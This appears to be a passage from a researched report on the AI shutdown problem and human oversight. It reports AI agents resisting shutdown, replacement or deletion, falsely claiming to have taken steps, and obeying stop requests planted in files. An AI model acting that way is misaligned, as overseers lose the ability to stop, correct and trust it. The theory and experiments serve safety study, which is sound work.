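A person who approves everything adds nothing, since the result is the same 4 that the agent would get by acting alone. The agent also has no reason to bypass this person. To an outside observer, the oversight appears effective because the agent always asks for approval and the switch always works.

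The coin-tosser makes things worse, so an agent that cares about the result would do better to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing a supervisor is sometimes right. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Where real supervisors fall in the table is an empirical question about attention and judgement.

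### When the system is sure of itself

The threshold of 2f + m < 1 depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the list is right, acting is worth 9.7, and deferring is better only when 49.5f + m is below 1. Even if the person catches every bad batch, deferring is then better only if they wrongly stop fewer than about 2 per cent of the good ones. A completely certain agent gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that deferring to an error-prone human is never the best option for a system without uncertainty.

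This can do harm when a confident system is wrong. Suppose the list is wrong but the agent is certain it is right. The agent calculates that acting is worth 10, sends the invitations and leaves the office 20 worse off, just when the office most needed somebody to step in. The game uses the system's own probabilities and its own estimates of f and m, so a system that underrates people's judgement will bypass them too often.

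Making the system less certain helps only up to a point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a system that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful.

Ordinary training methods may also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. A system learning from those choices mistakes the inconsistency for irrationality, so it has less reason to defer to people. The paper therefore proposes dropping the assumption that people can always rank two options.

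The game also assumes that the system is trying to do what is valuable to the person. A system that had learned some other goal would gain little from the person's knowledge of U. So the game explains why a well-meaning system would keep its off switch, but people need the switch most when a system has a different goal.

### Learners that people can safely interrupt

A different problem arises when people interrupt a system that is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going outside drops to about 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. Nobody meant to discourage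 outdoor work, but the robot learned from the interruptions as if they were part of its task.

A learner is safely interruptible if it ends up doing what would be best with no further interruptions, even after it has been interrupted many times. Orseau and Armstrong first make an interruption override the robot's choice of action for a while. The learning process then handles the interruption as if the robot had chosen to stop.

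Whether this is enough depends on how the learner updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, rates an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if the robot didn't take that one. A forced stop therefore doesn't lower the ratings of earlier actions. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that actually came next, so a stop does lower the ratings of the actions that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, policy-gradient methods have the same weakness as Sarsa. Developers use such methods to train language models, so today's agents may not be safely interruptible in this sense.

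The proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep exploring, so an emergency stop button can't work every time at first. The probability that pressing it has any effect starts below 1 and rises towards 1 as learning goes on.

Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. A booking agent that acts as if nobody will ever stop it again has no reason to save its progress or keep its records consistent in case somebody does. Safe interruptibility removes one motive for resisting a stop, but someone else has to make sure stopping the agent leaves the system in a safe state.

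Finally, the result concerns what a system learns from being interrupted. An agent built on a language model may have been trained on text about off switches, and it can infer that a shutdown would hinder its goal even if nobody has ever interrupted it.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A useless agent could easily meet the first two requirements. His theorems concern the difficulty of meeting all three.

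By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The theorem holds under six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care about manipulating the button for its own sake.

According to the Second Theorem, useful agents will often have such preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its run is short if someone presses the button early and long otherwise, and in either case it can discover between 0 and 5 facts. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it has no preference between a short run with 5 facts and a long run with 2. It must then prefer a long run with 3 facts to the short run with 5. So each short run can tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short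 run and a long run, at most 6 are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to care whether anyone presses the button.

The Third Theorem shows that an agent willing to accept less now for more later will, in some cases, also accept less now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice for that influence. This creates a trade-off, because people want patience in an agent that has to carry out long projects.

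Thornley uses the theorems to identify assumptions, at least one of which a safe agent must violate. One option is to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. He doubts that anyone could be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough, because "manipulation" is a complicated concept and engineers are poor at predicting what AI systems will do.

Thornley sees more promise in dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none if the lawyer's salary rises by £100. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them prefer law. An agent could similarly lack a preference between short and long runs, yet prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. He was still investigating whether training can produce such an agent.

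*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. An agent may prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop once someone asks, because ignoring the request often risks a worse outcome. An agent that respects human preferences would also care whether it had tried to evade an order, so it would fail to meet one of the theorem's conditions.

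This is a good reply for agents that do have that respect, but Thornley doubts that developers could tell whether an agent has it. The reply also doesn't address what an agent does before it is asked to stop. An agent that would obey every request to stop could still make such requests rarer, for instance by reporting only its successes.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Giving obedience a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept being stopped. If obeying a stop command is worth 1,000 points, the agent will disobey to complete a task worth 1,001, and raising the score to a million only raises the threshold. Benavoli and colleagues show that adding a score for obedience to the score for the task can't produce an agent that is both useful and reliably willing to shut down.

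They propose two changes. The value of shutting down should depend on what the person has said, so that the agent has no standing reason to seek or avoid shutdown. Obedience should also have lexical priority, meaning that the agent would first check which options comply with the stop command and consider the task only when choosing among those, so no amount of success at the task could make up for disobedience.

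*Absolutist AI* (2023) makes an earlier case for absolute rules of this kind but acknowledges that the system will have a motive to find loopholes in its duties. Developers therefore have to specify those duties precisely and succeed in training the system to follow them. For example, they would have to specify whether the booking agent has shut down if it ends its session but leaves a scheduled task that restarts it the next morning. Benavoli and colleagues concede that their own rule, although simple to state, is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

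Another problem is that the agent can never be quite sure its inbox contains no unread stop command. If compliance outranks everything else, it should keep checking instead of doing any work. A designer can tell it to ignore doubts below some threshold, but must then choose the threshold, and compliance no longer has quite absolute priority.

### A system whose main goal is to shut down

Conitzer gives the system the primary goal of shutting itself down and makes the useful task its second choice. A system of ordinary ability can't reach its off switch, so it works on the task. One that is much more capable than its developers expected reaches the switch and turns itself off. He compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

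To arrange this, the developers put the system inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The outer one is as strong as they can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so any ability that would worry them should be enough to escape it, and the off switch lies just outside it. If they are worried about unrestricted web access, for example, they can set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it.

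This design is attractive because nobody has to recognise the danger or be willing to give up a profitable system. Conitzer contrasts it with designs in which the system merely lets people switch it off, which work well only if people correctly judge when to do so and then act.

He also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to reach the switch.
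2. Developers test a system that falls between the two before they build a dangerous one.
3. That system does use the switch immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong", and the fourth may be the hardest to believe, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. He also worries that the system might waste time looking for a way out, shut itself down destructively, or work well for years and find the switch only after people have come to depend on it.

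*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how a system rewarded in training for taking steps towards shutdown may come to value the steps themselves and stay on to keep collecting the reward. A system that prefers to be shut down might also misbehave to make people switch it off, which is the "cause" half of Thornley's First Theorem. Conitzer suggests promising to shut the system down if it does the task reasonably well. Good work would then be an easier way to get shut down than misbehaving, provided the system believes the promise.

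### What the experiments measure

Researchers have tested language models for shutdown resistance, but they have counted very different things. In an early experiment that Benavoli and colleagues describe, models had to complete a short series of tasks after a warning that a shutdown was coming. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally takes precedence over a user's instructions. The set-up was contrived, so the results show that resistance can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

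In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models realistic workplace scenarios that contained no harmful instructions. In scenarios built around a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, the agents took a risky action in 15.8 per cent of cases. These were actions such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data, so the figure does not measure how often agents refused to stop. The rate was higher, at 26.0 per cent, in scenarios that tempted agents to save effort.

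Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured refusal more directly in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into records of agents at work and looked at what the model did next. Seven models went through 63,000 of these tests and could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests based on software repairs, 1.4 per cent of those based on real developers' sessions and 3.6 per cent of those based on command-line tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

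When the same request arrived as plain text with no way to verify it, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23.0 per cent. Some of this is reasonable caution, since anyone might have sent an unsigned message. But some models confirmed the signature and still carried on, often because they prioritised finishing the task. One model treated a message about its token budget, which told it to stop immediately, as a reason to finish quickly.

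In 77 per cent of the failures in the tests without verification, the agent didn't refuse or ask for a delay but still didn't stop. An operator who watches only for objections would miss most of these failures.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models and covers more than shutdown. A simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, give up access or hand its work to a replacement. Agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes across 15 models. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a newer model can resist much less often than an older one from the same developer. In 70 per cent of the episodes where agents resisted, or about 18 per cent of all episodes, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

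| What the agent faced | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless scenario with a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions | A risky action, such as deception | 15.8% |
| An order to stop, with a signature it could check | Not stopping | 0.8–3.6%, depending on the kind of task |
| A decision about its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining | Preventing, delaying or reversing the change | 26.4% |

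The last rate depends heavily on what counts as delay. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61 per cent, but in 43 per cent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this against the model because the person had already delegated the decision. Deferring can be reasonable, as they accept, and it is what a good system does in the off-switch game.

The reasons for resistance also differ. The agent blocked permanent deletion in 24 per cent of episodes and restriction in 12 per cent, which fits the idea that agents act to protect themselves. But a coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes normally, and in 54 per cent when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. A conscientious employee might also hesitate in that case, and the better remedy is to back up the notes.

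The agents' statements were a poor guide to their actions. In 35 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the necessary step but never did. In another 9 per cent, it falsely claimed to have taken a step. Anyone who asks an agent to stop should therefore check the logs rather than rely on its reply.

The agents' behaviour also depended on what would happen if they did nothing. They blocked the outcome in 82 per cent of the self-preservation cases when they had to carry out the step themselves, but in fewer than half when the change was scheduled to go ahead unless they intervened. This is some support for systems that stop by default, although agents were also more likely to interfere openly in that arrangement.

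Even a low rate of ignoring stop requests matters when there are many agents. If 700 agents, as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, each had a 3.6 per cent chance of ignoring a request to stop, about 25 would carry on. An operator can send the request first, but has to be ready to use other means to cut off any agents that ignore it.

### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent can also be too willing to stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent shut itself down for a stranger with a copied display name. Twenty AI researchers had spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of files. The study documents eleven failures, including agents obeying people who didn't own them and partial takeovers of a system. Because it was exploratory, it shows that these failures occur but doesn't estimate how often.

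Biyani and colleagues tested the same weakness by hiding stop requests, which agents should have ignored, in files and query results that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Grok 4.6 in 15, GPT-5.6-Sol in 12 and Fable 5 in one. Qwen never stopped, but this is less impressive because it also failed on 47.5 per cent of genuine requests. The numbers are rough, with only 32 runs per model, but models that readily obeyed real requests also tended to obey planted ones.

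None of these runs included a signature check. Adding one should help with both problems, because the agent would no longer have to guess who sent a message from its wording. It would also make the signing key worth stealing, since a thief could use it to stop every agent that trusts it. The hiring office should still be able to revoke the agent's password, which works whether or not the agent believes the person giving the order.

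## How attention and judgement fail in people who supervise automation

In the off-switch game, whether a system should defer to a person depends on how often that person stops something good or misses something bad. Psychologists were measuring such errors decades before language models existed, mostly in people watching simulated aircraft instruments. Their results matter to the hiring office because someone has to notice a fault before the manager will revoke a password over it.

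### Fading attention, complacency and bias

When people watch for rare events during monotonous work, such as monitoring a computer network for intruders, their attention fades and they detect a smaller share of the events as time passes, even though they keep trying. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Researchers measure it by comparing the share of events that people detect early and late in a session. It also occurs without automation, for example when a guard watches an empty car park.

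Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely because it usually works. It typically appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention, so the person spends more time on those tasks and checks the automation less. This is sensible enough until the automation fails. To measure complacency, researchers make the automation miss some faults and count how many the person catches.

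Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation over other evidence, even when the recommendation is wrong. The recommendation itself triggers the bias, so it can happen in the first minute of a shift. The person either doesn't look at the other evidence or looks at it and discounts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a strict way to measure it. Researchers record a person's own judgement, show them the system's output, and count how often a wrong output overturns a right judgement. This excludes cases where the person would have been wrong anyway.

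Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it. Staff make this error if the office's screening software rejects everyone over fifty without raising an alert and they don't notice. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A member of staff makes this error if they reject a well-qualified applicant because the software recommends it, even though her excellent references are open on the screen. Fading attention and complacency mostly lead to omissions, while automation bias can lead to both. With either kind of error, the person believes all is well, so they have no reason to stop the system.

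### The founding experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

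After about 20 minutes, people whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The variation probably kept people checking, because they never settled on how far to trust the automation. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught failures very efficiently whatever the automation's reliability, so half an hour of watching was not enough by itself to cause the problem. This is a concern for the many workplaces that add supervising AI to a job that already fills the day.

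In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and results in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half had the aid, which monitored the system, announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

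Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, or 3 per cent, while students with it missed 2.44, or 41 per cent. On another six occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, which students could have detected by glancing at the gauges or the map. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

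These students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its announcements and its advice were each right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. So a company that surveys its supervisors and finds them sceptical of the software has learned little about how they use it.

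The aid nevertheless improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because it helped so much with the ordinary ones. Those five extra correct responses are worth having if the missed events are trivial, but not if they include something as serious as an engine fire.

Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students, some working alone and some in pairs. Working in pairs did not reduce errors of either kind, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. However, they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. An instruction gives people something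 to check, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid hasn't mentioned.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Training can still help. Skitka's best training cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed by about a third, though they still followed more than two in five.

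The review also links complacency to doing several tasks at once. *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, cites work that found automation bias in people with only one task, possibly because the system's output took a lot of work to verify. Giving supervisors fewer other duties should therefore help them monitor a system, but it may help less when they have to judge a series of complicated recommendations.

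### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

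| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car first detected the pedestrian, but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software calculated that a collision was imminent, and held back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

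An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that such an operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the operator in the car had spent 34 per cent of her driving time looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same road earlier in the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had done too little about that risk. The company filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had stopped putting a second operator in the car.

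The NTSB says that removing the second operator removed a layer of safety, but Skitka's students did no better in pairs than alone. These findings may be compatible. A colleague in the car could have taken over the note-taking, and the operator would have found it hard to hide a phone from them, whereas Skitka's co-pilots had arithmetic problems to solve. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a second supervisor halves the number of misses.

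One crash can't establish a psychological mechanism, since boredom could also explain why an operator watches television at work. The report is more conclusive about the design. While its system was driving, Uber switched off the car manufacturer's collision warning and emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Uber's software then suppressed hard braking for a second, because the company was concerned about false alarms, and didn't alert the operator when that second began. The main protection in an emergency was therefore an operator who had to notice the danger unaided, after the car had driven itself for 19 minutes. Uber later kept the manufacturer's systems on, removed the delay, restored the second operator and monitored operators' attention in real time.

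### Doctors with training in AI

The students in the early experiments were not experts, and their aid only announced simple events. A language model produces fluent advice on questions that the supervisor may find hard. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, that tested whether training protects doctors from such advice when it is wrong.

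The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using conventional resources, and could also consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberately inserted errors in three of the six cases.

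Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then marked the answers. They judged the range of diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Scores for the single most likely diagnosis were 90.5 per cent with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Under the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, a reasonable alternative earned half marks, so these scores are not the share of physicians who got the diagnosis right.

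The averages understate the damage in the flawed cases, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 23 points (2 × 11.6) on those cases.

The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't know from it how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made by themselves, or whether six recommendations with three errors were still better than none. People would also soon stop using a real product that was wrong half the time. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that 20 hours of training is not enough, but they can't show whether it helped.

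Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a colleague has the same effect, so the problem isn't peculiar to AI. They think physicians should aim to match their trust to the accuracy of the advice. They have a point about the cause, since the trial didn't compare ChatGPT with a human adviser. But if a hospital relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes, the fact that they would also miss a colleague's doesn't make it any safer. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a colleague's mistake reaches only a few patients.

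Matching trust to accuracy is also difficult. Suppose a physician knows that a model is right 95 per cent of the time but cannot tell which answers are wrong. She will make the fewest mistakes by accepting every answer, but she will then catch none of the model's errors. To be useful as a supervisor, she needs some sign of how reliable the model is in each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warning cues for this purpose in a separate trial with 72 physicians.

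Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
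|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at routine results would see no reason to prefer its senior staff. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. As in the Qazi trial, the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so nobody knows what ratings the radiologists would have given without a suggestion. The researchers supplied the suggestions and set the error rate at 30 per cent, so the figures show how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how often a hospital's AI product misleads them.

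### Soldiers, annotators and simple pictures

People also follow wrong advice on tasks that they can do well alone, so difficulty doesn't fully explain why they follow it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants classified pictures made up of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for pictures with 60 per cent dark cells. People without the AI misclassified 4 per cent of those pictures, while people with it misclassified 35 per cent, or 32 per cent if they had been told beforehand that it could make mistakes.

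The warning had a clearer effect in the second phase of the experiment. People who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24 per cent of the same kind of picture. Those who had been warned misclassified 15 per cent, and those who had never had the AI misclassified 6 per cent. Results varied widely within every group that used the AI. Some people almost never followed its bad advice and others nearly always did, so an average is a poor guide to how good a particular supervisor is.

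The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Requiring staff to justify overrides in writing, but not approvals, is therefore likely to produce errors of commission.

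*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. After practice rounds, participants received advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. On the easy items, the odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower for people from West Point than for members of the public with similar practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and experience with it, though the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. The difference may reflect military training or the kind of person West Point admits. Experience with AI had no clear relation to how often people followed wrong advice.

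### Overriding a system that is right

A supervisor who distrusts everything will never follow bad advice, but will also reject a lot of good advice. Researchers call this disuse or algorithm aversion. False alarms are a common cause, because when most alarms are false, people learn to ignore even the real ones.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of people's skill in using AI must measure both wrongful overrides and automation bias, because a test that counted only the mistakes people caught would give the best score to someone who rejects everything. The paper cites an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. Explanations may therefore reduce wrongful overrides while increasing automation bias, and a study that counted only one of these errors would get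 a misleading result.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* measured both. Participants judged whether two pictures showed the same person, and in one version of the experiment they saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. When the AI was wrong, it contradicted a right answer in 74 per cent of cases, and people kept their right answer in 84 per cent of those. When the AI was right, it contradicted a wrong answer in 11 per cent of cases, and people kept their wrong answer in 41 per cent of those.

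Multiplying these figures gives the share of all cases in which people handled the disagreement badly:

*giving up a right answer for wrong advice: 0.74 × 0.16 ≈ 12 per cent of wrong-advice cases*

*keeping a wrong answer against right advice: 0.11 × 0.41 ≈ 4 per cent of right-advice cases*

The second percentage is smaller, but it applies to more cases, because a good system gives right advice far more often than wrong. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, wrongful refusals would occur in about 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 per cent of all cases and wrongful acceptances in about 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 per cent. The supervisor's main fault would then be too little trust, even though a wrong recommendation is more dangerous than a right one.

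In the remaining 26 per cent of cases that the AI got wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so the AI had nothing to contradict and no advice appeared. People's own answers were right in 89 per cent of the cases that the AI got right but only 74 per cent of those that it got wrong, presumably because some pairs of faces are hard for both. Safety arguments often rely on multiplying the two error rates together, which assumes that the errors are independent. If the AI and the person each failed on 5 per cent of cases independently, both would fail on only 0.25 per cent. But if they find the same cases difficult, the true figure is higher, and the calculation overstates how much safety the supervisor adds.

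### Whether people and AI do better together

Supervisors who make both kinds of error can leave the human-AI pair performing worse than one of its members alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to a language model and found no significant improvement over conventional resources. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Physicians with access to the model mostly failed to benefit from the better answers it could give, perhaps because they dismissed good suggestions or asked for them badly.

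A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to improve results when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to worsen them when the AI was better. Pairs did relatively badly at making decisions and relatively well at creating content.

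A plausible reason is that people who are better than the system can usually tell when it is wrong, while people who are worse than it overrule it at the wrong moments. Gaube and colleagues define synergy as ideally meaning that the pair outperforms either alone, so it is a realistic aim mainly where people still have something to add. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have become much more capable since then, so adding a person now tends to reduce accuracy on more tasks.

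Some doctors now draw that conclusion openly. In August 2026 JAMA published an essay arguing that AI alone may come to provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least in parts of medicine. Medical Economics reports the essay's claim that AI alone does better than the combination wherever AI is consistently better than people alone. As a summary of average accuracy, this agrees with the meta-analysis. But an average can hide a few disastrous mistakes that a human would find obvious. A hospital may keep a physician in charge to catch those mistakes, or because patients want someone who can answer for the decision.

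The result also depends on how people and AI work together. Most randomised trials have used written cases, whereas *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived by voice while a physician was still questioning a simulated patient. It cites a later trial of GPT-4 in which physicians' performance improved modestly, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have had AI training or use the model as part of a collaborative routine. Its own results include a sign of overreliance. So the loss in the meta-analysis isn't inevitable, but a company that claims its supervisors improve on its AI should be able to produce a comparison with the AI alone.

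### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If 100 of the 10,000 decisions made by the office's software are wrong, a supervisor who catches 30 per cent of the errors will miss 70. That detection rate is already low, and it falls as the software improves. The NTSB report cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

In the table below, the developer cuts the error rate to a tenth. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the supervisor's catch rate then drops to 10 per cent.

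| Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors let through | Decisions reviewed for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 | 333 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 | 3,333 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 | 10,000 |

The applicants are much better off in the last row than in the first, with 9 errors instead of 70, but nearly all of the improvement came from the software. The supervisor now reads 10,000 decisions to catch one mistake. At 200 decisions a day, that takes ten working weeks, and they are unlikely to still be reading carefully by the end. People who approve an AI agent's requests face a similar problem, called approval fatigue. The supervisor also gets less practice at dealing with errors, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in the 1980s.

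Rare errors are harder to catch even for a supervisor who never tires, for the same reason that most of an automatic monitor's alarms are false when emergencies are rare. Suppose a warning sign, such as a low score for an applicant with an excellent CV, appears in 90 per cent of wrong decisions and 5 per cent of right ones. If 100 decisions in 10,000 are wrong, about 15 per cent of the decisions with the sign are wrong. If only 10 in 10,000 are wrong, that share falls below 2 per cent. A sensible supervisor who sees the sign will then nearly always conclude that the software is right, and will nearly always be correct.

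Acting on the sign anyway brings back the cost of wrongful overrides. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, h the share of those that the supervisor catches, and w the share of right decisions that they wrongly reverse. If every catch repairs one error and every wrongful reversal creates one, supervision reduces the number of errors only when

*p × h > (1 − p) × w*

If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong and the supervisor catches 30 per cent of those errors, w must stay below about 0.3 per cent for supervision to reduce the total number of errors. In 10,000 decisions, a supervisor who wrongly reversed 1 per cent of the right ones would correct 30 errors and create 99, leaving the office with 169 errors instead of 100. If 0.1 per cent of decisions are wrong and the catch rate is the same, w must stay below about 0.03 per cent, or three wrongful reversals per 10,000 right decisions.

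Hardly anyone judges job applicants that accurately. But if some errors matter far more than others, catching one of the serious ones can outweigh hundreds of needless reversals. It may therefore be worth employing a supervisor who looks only for a few serious kinds of failure and has good evidence when one occurs, even when it isn't worth employing someone to reread every decision.

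## How people supervise AI agents that ask for approval

Approval prompts are a common way for people to supervise an AI agent while it works. The agent's model proposes an action, such as running a command, and the software around it checks whether the action needs permission. If it does, the software displays the request and waits for a response. The person can allow the action once, refuse it or, in many products, allow every action of that kind from then on.

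An agent that asks for approval waits for a person's answer before taking the action, so that person can stop it. But they often lack the knowledge to use this power well, and they have to answer a long series of questions about small, mostly harmless actions.

### What the person can judge

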